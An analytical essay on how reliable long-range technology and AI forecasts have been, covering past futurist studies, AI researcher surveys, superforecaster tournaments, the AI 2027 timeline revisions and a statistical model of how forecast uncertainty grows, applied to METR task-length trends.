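The most basic problem is vague wording. He cites a 1964 prediction of reliable weather forecasts, which sets no threshold for reliability, and another from the same year that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000. That could mean one vaccine against everything, which does not exist, or widespread vaccination against several diseases, which was hardly a prediction even in 1964. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, or a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figures were slightly lower, at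 about 370 parts per million and 6.1 billion.

His second obstacle is that even precise forecasts can be impossible to check, because the data have disappeared or never existed. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the two sources Mullins's team found had no figures for that year. Other forecasts were about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer existed by the forecast dates.

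Third, forecasters rarely say how confident they are, so nobody can measure their calibration. Fourth, there is usually no baseline to compare the results with, such as a poll of ordinary educated people from the same year or a simple extension of past trends.

The fifth obstacle is that the forecasters had little reason to try hard, since as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. The sixth is that no one knows which methods worked. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen and that quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Mullins's figures contradict the finding about experts. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in her statistics came true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 based on quantitative trends. But her figures can't separate the effect of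 the method from that of the subject, because the expert forecasts come almost entirely from RAND's panels, who were asked about gravity control and superweapons, while many of the trend forecasts concern the growth of cities.

Finally, Muehlhauser doubts that past forecasters are a good guide to present ones, who ask different questions and may have had training in calibration. The funder's situation is also different because she can ask her expert for a definition and a probability. That would remove the first and third obstacles, but only for whoever scores the forecast in 2036.

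### Two verdicts on the futurists

Reviews of individual futurists have run into the same difficulties. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued in an essay that the track record of futurists "seems fine". He had paid Arb Research to collect predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and to score them for accuracy and difficulty. Heinlein did worst, but Karnofsky thought the three science-fiction writers had got enough difficult predictions right to answer people who dismiss all long-range prediction as hopeless. Later that year the programmer Dan Luu reviewed well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list, including Ray Kurzweil, and found that all of them had poor records.

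Karnofsky and Luu reviewed different people and judged them by different standards. Luu thought the scoring behind Karnofsky's essay was too lenient, and he marked vague or partly correct predictions more severely. Karnofsky was arguing that long-range prediction isn't hopeless, so he only needed to find some writers who were right about difficult things fairly often. Luu wanted to know whose methods a reader could rely on today, which ruled out writers who were wrong half the time.

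The 45% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts that came true is a respectable share for radical ideas 33 years ahead. But they wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, and Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true. If they had put 90% on each one, their Brier score would have been 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. On that reading, they were good at thinking of things that might happen and very bad at estimating how likely those things were. Kahn and Wiener might have objected to being scored this way, since they also wrote that the book wasn't an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, and that uncertainty is usually very great in any study looking more than five or ten years ahead.

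### A starting figure for the funder

Despite these faults, the record gives the funder a starting estimate. Of Mullins's 423 forecasts, 36% came true within the allowed window, 20% came true outside it, and 44% had not come true when she published. If those outside the window were split evenly between early and late, about 46% of the events had happened by the time their windows closed. Albright's experts, using a different method, found almost the same share, 45%. So if the funder knew only that somebody had forecast an event for 2036, she might start with slightly less than an even chance that it will have happened by then or a few years later.

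In the 2013 study, forecasts for more than ten years ahead got the date roughly right 14% of the time. She should not start with that figure, because the failures include events that came early. An expert who predicts that AI will take over remote work in 2036 is also wrong if it happens in 2029, the outcome that would do most damage to her programme.

The 45% figure is less reliable than the number of forecasts behind it suggests. Mullins's 423 forecasts come from 16 documents, and many concern the year 2000, so a single surprise, such as a change in the price of oil, could have made dozens of them wrong. The record also contains only events that somebody thought worth forecasting, so the funder can't use it to estimate how likely AI is to do something that none of her experts has mentioned.

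The funder might want to raise the figure because AI is a computing technology. Albright found about 80% accuracy in computing and communications. Kott and Perconti's statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though they couldn't tell why from their data. Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers and communications had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for some time, so forecasters could extend the trend. This supports a higher figure only if her expert's forecast also extends an existing trend. The forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" did, because firms were already using computers in 1967. The high-IQ machines of the 1964 study also belonged to computing, but no one had yet built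 one.

### Steady trends and first inventions

Steady quantities have generally been easier to forecast than new inventions. In Mullins's data, forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, a higher rate than any other method with a reasonable number of cases. Forecasts about population succeeded 41% of the time. Kahn and Wiener expected something like this. They thought large aggregates, such as demand for recreation, could be planned for much further ahead than anything that depends on a unique chain of events.

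Forecasts can still fail when they have a measured trend to extend. Those about the economy, a subject with plenty of statistics, succeeded only 18% of the time, the worst result of any field. The population reached the figure that RAND's panel expected in 2100 about 80 years early. A trend is easy to forecast while it stays steady, but forecasters can't be sure in advance how long that will be. Statistical models can estimate from a trend's past behaviour how far it is likely to stray, but they need a long series of measurements.

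No such series exists for the date of a first invention. Gordon and Helmer admitted that their method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs and only narrowed down the dates of things that could be extrapolated from the present. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay on lessons from earlier futurists, advises giving wide ranges for the timing of innovations and following trends in the many things that go into them, instead of just counting years.

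The funder's expert has to do both kinds of forecasting at once. He can extend the growth in computing power, or in the length of tasks that models complete, and the record of earlier forecasts of that sort gives him some reason for confidence. He also has to say what point on the curve corresponds to models doing most remote work, and he has no past data for that because it has never happened. RAND's panel faced the same problem with weather forecasts. Meteorologists could measure their accuracy improving from year to year, but the year in which forecasts became "reliable" depended on how much accuracy someone chose to require.

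## How past AI forecasts turned out

AI forecasters have made large errors in both directions. From the 1950s until well into this century, the best-known forecasts overestimated how quickly AI would progress. Since about 2022, most of the milestones anyone has checked have arrived earlier than forecasters expected.

### Dates that came too soon

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, published forecasts for the next ten years. They expected a computer to become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat the chess champion in 1997, after 39 years instead of ten. When the theorem forecast came true depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question that had been open since the 1930s. If that result is too minor,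 the forecast may not have come true until 2026.

In 1965 Simon made a bolder prediction in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*: within twenty years, machines would be capable of any work a person can do, which is roughly what survey teams now call HLMI. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, predicted in *Computation* that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Simon's deadline passed in 1985 and Minsky's, on any normal length of a generation, in the 1990s. Both men were leading experts, but they seem to have assumed that the remaining steps would be about the same size as the early ones, when programs went from nothing to proving theorems in logic within a few years.

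People repeat these forecasts because they were so wrong, which makes them a poor sample. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a better one in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They started with 257 statements about AI's future, dating from 1950 onwards, that the Singularity Institute, a research group, had collected. They selected the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, reduced each to a single year, and measured how many years ahead of the forecast it fell. More than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' forecasts looked much like non-experts', and that recent forecasts looked much like those that had already failed.

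The comparison with non-experts became the paper's best-known result, though it is often repeated as a stronger claim. BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* says that a 2012 study, apparently this one, found experts' long-term predictions about AI to be no more accurate than public opinion. Armstrong and Sotala compared how the two groups' predicted dates were spread. They could not have found that experts were no more accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived and most of the forecasts could not yet be checked.

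Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts later traced the result of that comparison between experts and non-experts to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The public dataset didn't divide people into those two groups. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, it found that researchers working specifically on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, who gave earlier dates than most people outside the field. The spreadsheet error doesn't affect the clustering of forecasts at 15 to 25 years, but that clustering may partly reflect who chose to publish a date, since someone who expects AI soon has more reason to say so in public than someone who expects nothing for a century.

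In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. When an interviewer asked him about this in July 2025, he said he had been "wrong by about a factor of three", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He explained that this was partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical professions are. Tripling his five-year estimate gives 2031, so his correction was itself a forecast. He had also conflated programs reading scans better than radiologists with hospitals employing fewer radiologists, which may happen years later.

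Overconfident short-range forecasts are still common. The blogger jessicata collects dated predictions about AI every year and grades the ones that have come due. By her grades, eight of eleven predictions about 2025 overestimated AI progress. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Jessicata warns of a selection effect like the one in Armstrong and Sotala's data, since people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect AI to be impressive.

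Several of these misses were small. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. The blogger marked this false as of September 2025. A year after that deadline, according to an Anthropic securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions. Another forecaster predicted that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, by the end of 2025. The best score she found was 37%, but in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. The forecaster who expected a Millennium Prize problem to be solved in 2025 was wrong by about nine months.

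### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. The respondent counts below come from its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI by | Years away |
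|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Nobody can check the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) until it arrives. But Grace's team also asked about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel, and AI has since reached many of them. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) graded the first two surveys.

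The 2016 respondents did well. Alexander compared each milestone with their median date and found that they had expected six too early and six too late. Their median date for AI writing a good high-school history essay was 2023, the year he judged that it happened. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% intervals. They had been almost sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by the time he checked, but it hadn't.

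In summer 2022 Grace asked a new group the same questions, with the same wording. This time AI reached nine milestones earlier than the median predicted date and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% intervals. Some had already happened before the survey. An AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the respondents expected that milestone in 2027. Three months after the survey closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. The respondents were barely better at ranking milestones than at dating them. Their predicted order had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

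Alexander doubts that the first group knew much more than the second. He thinks people without a detailed view pick a number of years that sounds right, such as a few for something easy and fifty for something very hard. He compares this with Platt's law, a joke that AI is always thirty years away. If everyone did this, each date would have slipped by six years between the surveys. The median slip was three years, halfway between that and everyone keeping their original dates. On this account the 2016 respondents were lucky, because AI reached the medium-hard milestones at about the time their stock answer implied, while the same answer given six years later was badly wrong.

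The 2022 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 group for five of the 32 milestones, and the two largest changes were in mathematics. In 2016 the median date for AI proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066. By 2022 it was 2037, which was much closer but still far too late. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. The 2016 survey looks much worse after ten years than it did after seven because its largest error was on a forecast that nobody could grade in 2023.

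The December 2024 survey was off by even more. Its median date for AI solving a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, thirty years away, as in Platt's law. The Russian broadcaster RTVI reported that in early September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations that describe how fluids flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

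The mix of respondents may explain part of this. According to Portfolio, Grace's team invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied. The team thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who have been publishing less at the conferences it drew its list from. Those researchers are the most likely to have seen unreleased systems doing mathematics. The team published the results in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers, and by then AI had overtaken one of the main forecasts.

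The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 12 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT came out. Grace and colleagues report that over the same year, the answer to a differently worded question, about when machines could take over every occupation, moved from 2164 to 2116. The difficulty of automating the last occupation can't have changed much in one year, but the surveyed researchers had seen something surprising and moved all their dates.

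### Superforecasters on AI

If AI researchers lack practice at forecasting, people selected for their skill at it might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked on the questions, partly in teams, writing out their reasons and trying to persuade one another (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

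One question was when a single system would meet four conditions, including solving job-interview programming problems and passing a two-hour Turing test in which judges try hard to tell it from a person. The median forecast was 2060 among the superforecasters and 2046 among the experts. Another question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1%, the experts at 3%, and the five AI specialists who answered at 9%.

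These questions are still open, but the institute scored the tournament's shorter-range ones in 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. AI reached it that July. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI.

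Discussion had also brought the superforecasters' forecasts closer together. Hadshar reports that the spread of their median dates for the four-condition system narrowed by 38% during the tournament, while the AI specialists' spread widened by 35%. The superforecasters' shorter-range misses suggest that they converged on a date that was too late, although to someone reading the results in 2023 they would have looked like the group that had reached an answer.

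Some older evidence suggests that good forecasters find AI harder than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, most about the next month or year. Metaculus's forecasts beat a simple rule based on how often similar things had happened before, by 1.25 points across all questions but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. Alexander points out that Metaculus may simply have chosen harder questions about AI.

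### Scoring the LEAP panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened.

On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, Todd forecast that the best AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again above the average for every group, and AI reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected AI to reach 80% reliability by the end of 2026 on tasks that take a person three hours. It did so in April. Todd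 had forecast six hours, which still looked about right in October.

Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The forecast for AI use at work was closer. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

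In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that reading their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have given quite accurate forecasts, which fits what happened to Amodei's forecast about code.

He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a system with a very low score may be only a few steps from a high one.

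The panel did better on the economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. For someone planning to retrain workers, this is the most relevant result. But it was an easier forecast, because GDP rarely changes much within a year or two, and a forecaster could have made it without knowing anything about AI. There could still be a large effect in 2030, because firms take time to reorganise work around a new technology.

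It is too early to score the panel's forecasts for 2030. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by then, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, and a 28% chance of slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant. One reader has argued that this summary misreports the experts' answers. Until the institute settles that, the figures are weak evidence of whether the panel has been too cautious about 2030 as well.

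Todd bases his conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI on benchmarks and revenue. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. Test-makers choose benchmark problems partly because a computer can mark them, and real tasks are messier. On real tasks, he argues, AI manages far shorter jobs than the influential forecasts imply. From June to October 2026, the length of the tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario predicts. Both can be right about their own data. Naam's is closer to the funder's question, which is about real remote work, but his main series covers only a few months.

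### How the AI 2027 authors changed their dates

The AI 2027 team has publicly revised its forecasts more often than anyone else, first towards later dates and then towards earlier ones. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". The team's new model put superintelligence in 2034, compared with late 2027 in the original scenario.

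*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario's numbers for 2025 with the real ones. It estimates that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories first, which gave about 65% or less. The scenario had the best models solving 85% of the problems on a standard coding benchmark by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

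Then the forecast dates started to move earlier. The table gives the median dates that two of the writers forecast for an "automated coder", their term for the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
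| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. New models had kept to the faster trend on METR's tests, so Kokotajlo now thought the length of task that AI can complete was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. He also cut his estimate of the length of task an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Both changes brought the date forward, though the second relied on his judgement about what the measurements mean.

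By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's. The forecasters had added two more ways of estimating the date, one from revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers, and found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar answers. Less than three months later, they had to change their dates again.

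METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace the whole human research staff of a leading AI company, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

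The November update depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The writers also say they published the update quickly and may have made modelling errors. Naam's figures, from the same month, suggest that AI is further behind their scenario than they think. If he is right, they may have to move their dates later again.

### What an early miss says about a ten-year forecast

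A ten-year forecast can go badly wrong in its first two years. If the funder had started her programme in December 2024 and relied on that month's survey, she would not have expected AI to produce a famous mathematical proof until the 2050s. She would have learned that this was wrong before the end of the programme's second year. She could then have asked for new forecasts, but she could not have undone the commitments she had already made.

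How much a miss like that should change her view of year ten depends on its cause. If the forecaster had the wrong speed, most of his other dates need to move as well. For example, if the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months rather than every five and a half, AI takes a little over seven years to reach the level he expected in ten. If he misjudged only one subject, she can infer less from the miss. Mathematics may be unusually easy for AI to learn because a computer can check a proof, in which case the miss is little guide to office work. Todd's results show some of both kinds of error. Forecasters expected slower progress in mathematics, programming and revenue than occurred, which suggests a general error about speed. They were close on GDP and employment, which the speed of AI research has so far affected little.

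Forecasts based on detailed models are uncertain too. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using comparisons such as the human brain, and then how soon developers would be able to afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her disputed assumptions have held up, but that her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Cotra had already moved her date to 2040 by 2022. AGI has not arrived, so her actual error is unknown. The twenty years is the gap between her forecast and newer ones, which could also be wrong.

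Perhaps the funder could correct her expert's date with a simple rule, such as doubling or halving the wait. We can compare the predicted wait with the actual one for the following forecasts.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer is chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1958) | 10 years | 39 years | 3.9 |
| AI writes a good history essay (survey, 2016) | 7 years | 7 years | 1 |
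| AI proves publishable theorems (survey, 2016) | 50 years | 10 years at most | 0.2 or less |
| AI solves a famous open problem (survey, 2024) | 30 years | 21 months | 0.06 |
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei, 2025) | 6 months | 18 months at most, at Anthropic | 3 or less |

After Deep Blue, a reader might have decided to multiply AI researchers' predicted waiting times by four. That rule would have moved the 2024 survey's date for the famous mathematical proof from 2054 to the 2140s. A reader who instead decided from the mathematics results to divide by five would have shortened Amodei's six-month forecast to five weeks.

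Todd's advice to stretch company leaders' forecasts by up to a year is more promising because it applies to one kind of forecaster. But he derived it after seeing the outcomes, from about 18 months of very short-range forecasts. Adding a year to Simon's twenty-year forecast would not have helped. The funder also can't use the advice to adjust a company leader's forecast for 2036, because nobody has scored enough of these leaders' long-range forecasts to say how wrong they tend to be.

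She could also try to extrapolate the revisions. The survey median for HLMI fell by 19 years between 2016 and 2024. If it kept falling at that rate, it would match the current year in about 2030. The same calculation in 2022, when the median had fallen by only two years in six, would have given about 2050, so two more surveys changed the result by 20 years. Anyone who extrapolated the AI 2027 group's revisions in January 2026 would have moved their dates later, just before the group moved its own dates earlier in three updates.

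A forecaster who knows which way he will revise next should make the change now. The group repeatedly moved its dates earlier in 2026, which suggests that it reacted too little each time, but nobody could be confident of that in April, and the next revision could go either way. The funder therefore has more reason to widen her expert's forecast than to shift it. If he says 2036, the lowest and highest ratios in the table give a range from the middle of 2027 to about 2065. Five hand-picked forecasts can't give proper odds, and the extremes overstate the usual error, but this range is close to the one her second expert offered at the start, 2028 to 2066.

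## Calculating how uncertainty grows with each further year

A forecaster who extends a measured trend can estimate uncertainty from the trend's own history instead of relying on a few past forecasting errors. The forecaster measures how far the trend tends to deviate in a single year, then uses a short formula to turn that into a range for any later year. The formula also shows whether anything special happens to the range after year five.

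### Steady growth with random shocks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, solar panels, Japanese beer and many industrial chemicals. They applied the same simple model to all 53. A cost falls by a steady percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock, and the next year's fall starts from the resulting cost, so shocks accumulate. In the model, a bad year for solar panels does not make a good one more likely, so every later cost is higher than it would have been.

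The researchers worked in logarithms, so halving a cost counts as the same step whether it started at $100 or $1. The usual size of a shock is *K*, the standard deviation of the yearly changes. Solar modules became about 10% cheaper each year, with a *K* of about 15%. DNA sequencing improved faster than anything else on the list, and its shocks were about as large as its average yearly improvement.

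Suppose a forecaster has *m* yearly changes to learn from. She averages them and extends the average for *t* years. She will be wrong for two reasons:

- New shocks will arrive. Each adds *K*² to the variance of her error, so *t* years of them add *K*²*t*.
- Her average is itself slightly wrong, because it comes from only *m* bumpy years. Its variance is *K*²/*m*. She repeats the same mistake every year, so after *t* years it is *t* times as large and its variance is *t*² times as large, or *K*²*t*²/*m*.

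Adding the two gives the variance of the whole error:

*K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The square root of this is the standard deviation, or spread. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of outcomes fall within one spread of the forecast, and 80% fall within 1.28 spreads. The table shows the calculation for someone with six years of data.

| Years ahead | Part due to new shocks (*t*) | Part due to the estimated trend (*t*²/6) | Spread |
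|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1*K* |
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.6*K* |
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 3.0*K* |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 3.5*K* |
| 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 5.2*K* |
| 20 | 20 | 66.7 | 9.3*K* |

Under this formula, uncertainty grows steadily, with no jump at year five. The spread increases by about 0.4*K* between years four and five, and by about the same between years five and six. This differs from Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of looking ahead in AI to driving in fog, which hides everything beyond a certain distance.

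Up to year six, new shocks contribute more to the error. After that, the error in the estimated trend contributes more, and by year 20 it accounts for over three-quarters of the variance. The change comes when *t* equals *m*, so it falls at year six only because this forecaster has six years of data. With 30 years of data, it would fall at year 30. A sensible rule of thumb is to be wary of any forecast that covers more years than the data behind it. AI forecasts reach that point early, because most of the useful measurements are only a few years old.

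### How well the formula did

Farmer and Lafond tested their model by making forecasts from each point in the past, using only the five most recent yearly changes. They forecast up to 20 years ahead and compared the 6,391 resulting forecasts with what had happened. The errors grew with the number of years ahead at about the rate the formula predicts, with no sign of a collapse in accuracy at any horizon.

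The squared errors were also about twice what the simple model predicted, even after the researchers allowed for having to estimate *K* from the same few years. This is probably because shocks come in runs, so one unusually good year tends to be followed by another. When the researchers built this into the model, it fitted the errors well at nearly every forecast distance. For a rough calculation, multiplying the simple model's spread by 1.4, the square root of two, is enough.

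With the corrected model and 33 years of data, they estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. This 17-year forecast included a probability, unlike nearly all the technology forecasts in Mullins's collection.

The test makes trends look slightly more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond used each complete record to decide which technologies were improving, so they dropped nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A real forecaster doesn't know which of today's trends will look like solar power in 20 years and which like nuclear power. At long distances, progress also tended to be slower than forecast, although for forecasts up to 11 years ahead this could easily be due to chance. All the records measure costs, whereas forecasting AI requires records of what a technology can do.

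### From task lengths to dates

The closest thing AI has to such a series is METR's task time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI model try the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, which is usually much less time than a person needs.

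A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. In round numbers, that is a working week at the end of 2026 and three doublings a year.

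The estimated doubling time depends on which years the forecaster includes. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days from data going back to 2019, 131 days from 2023 onwards, and 89 days from 2024 onwards. These rates give about 4, 6 and 8 doublings over two years, and 19, 28 and 41 over ten. The gap between the highest and lowest forecasts grows from between four and five doublings at two years to more than 22 at ten, although all the forecasts come from the same measurements. The *t*²/*m* term in the formula represents this source of uncertainty. A longer record normally helps, and Farmer and Lafond's errors shrank as they used more years, up to the 16 they could test. But older data help only if the old trend still holds, and the trend for AI seems to have changed.

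Three doublings a year is roughly the trend since early 2023, so *m* is about four. Choosing *K* takes some judgement. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. With the latest figure included, the rates are 1.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The true yearly scatter is probably larger, because each figure already smooths over many models. Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies have bigger shocks, and extending one of their fitted curves well past their data gives a *K* of about 1.2 doublings for something this fast. A reasonable round figure for *K* is one doubling a year.

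The spread is then 1.7 doublings at two years, 3.4 at five and 5.9 at ten. At ten years, an error of one spread means tasks are 60 times longer or shorter than forecast. At three doublings a year, though, 5.9 doublings take only about two years. When growth is this fast, a forecaster can be very unsure how capable AI will be in a given year and still be fairly sure when it will reach a given level.

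To get a date, the funder's expert has to say how long a time horizon is enough. Suppose he thinks AI will be able to do most remote work once its time horizon reaches a working year, which is 50 times the present length, or 5.6 doublings. A more cautious expert might require a time horizon a thousand or a million times longer than that, because ordinary jobs are much messier than METR's tests. The extra factor stands for the gap between doing well on the tests and doing the job, not for real tasks of that length.

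| Time horizon required on METR's tests | Doublings needed | Median date | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working year | 5.6 | Late 2028 | Spring 2028 to autumn 2029 |
| A thousand times longer | 15.6 | Early 2032 | End of 2030 to start of 2034 |
| A million times longer | 25.6 | Mid-2035 | 2033 to 2038 |

Each interval starts when the optimistic edge of the ability range reaches the required level and ends when the pessimistic edge does. The later side is always longer because a slow trend takes more time to make the same gain in ability.

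These intervals are much narrower than the 2028 to 2066 range the funder's second expert gave her. Allowing for shocks that come in runs widens the middle interval to between 2030 and 2035, which is still narrow. The calculation leaves out most of a careful forecaster's concerns. The median shifts by more than three years from one row to the next, and the formula doesn't determine which row to use. It also treats the trend as permanent.

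### What METR's tests leave out

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result a computer can score. METR times people who have the relevant skills but don't know the project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. Someone familiar with the code might need far less time. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so the million-fold row in the table isn't absurd.

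Naam calculates from internal company data that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. He estimates that benchmark scores imply task lengths 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. If that gap stayed the same size, it would matter little, because it equals about five doublings, which take about 20 months. But he thinks the gap is growing. If so, the dates in the table are too early, and the later ones are off by more.

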